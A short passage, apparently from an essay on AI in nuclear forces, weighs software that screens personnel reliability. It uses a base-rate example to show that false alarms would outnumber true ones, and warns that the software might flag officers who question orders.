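This looks like one of the better uses of AI in a nuclear force. The reviewers have time, and a mistaken flag is not a catastrophe. He points out that the US government already uses AI similarly for ordinary security clearances. It would still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 certified people are unfit, and that the software flags 90% of the unfit people and 1% of the others. It would flag 9 people correctly and about 100 wrongly. Reviewers who deferred to it would remove about 100 reliable people from their posts, and people who knew this might avoid asking for help with depression or drinking.

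The software would also need a definition of reliability. If a government trained it on the records of officers who had never caused trouble, the software might flag those who question orders, and they may be the people most likely to stop a mistaken launch.
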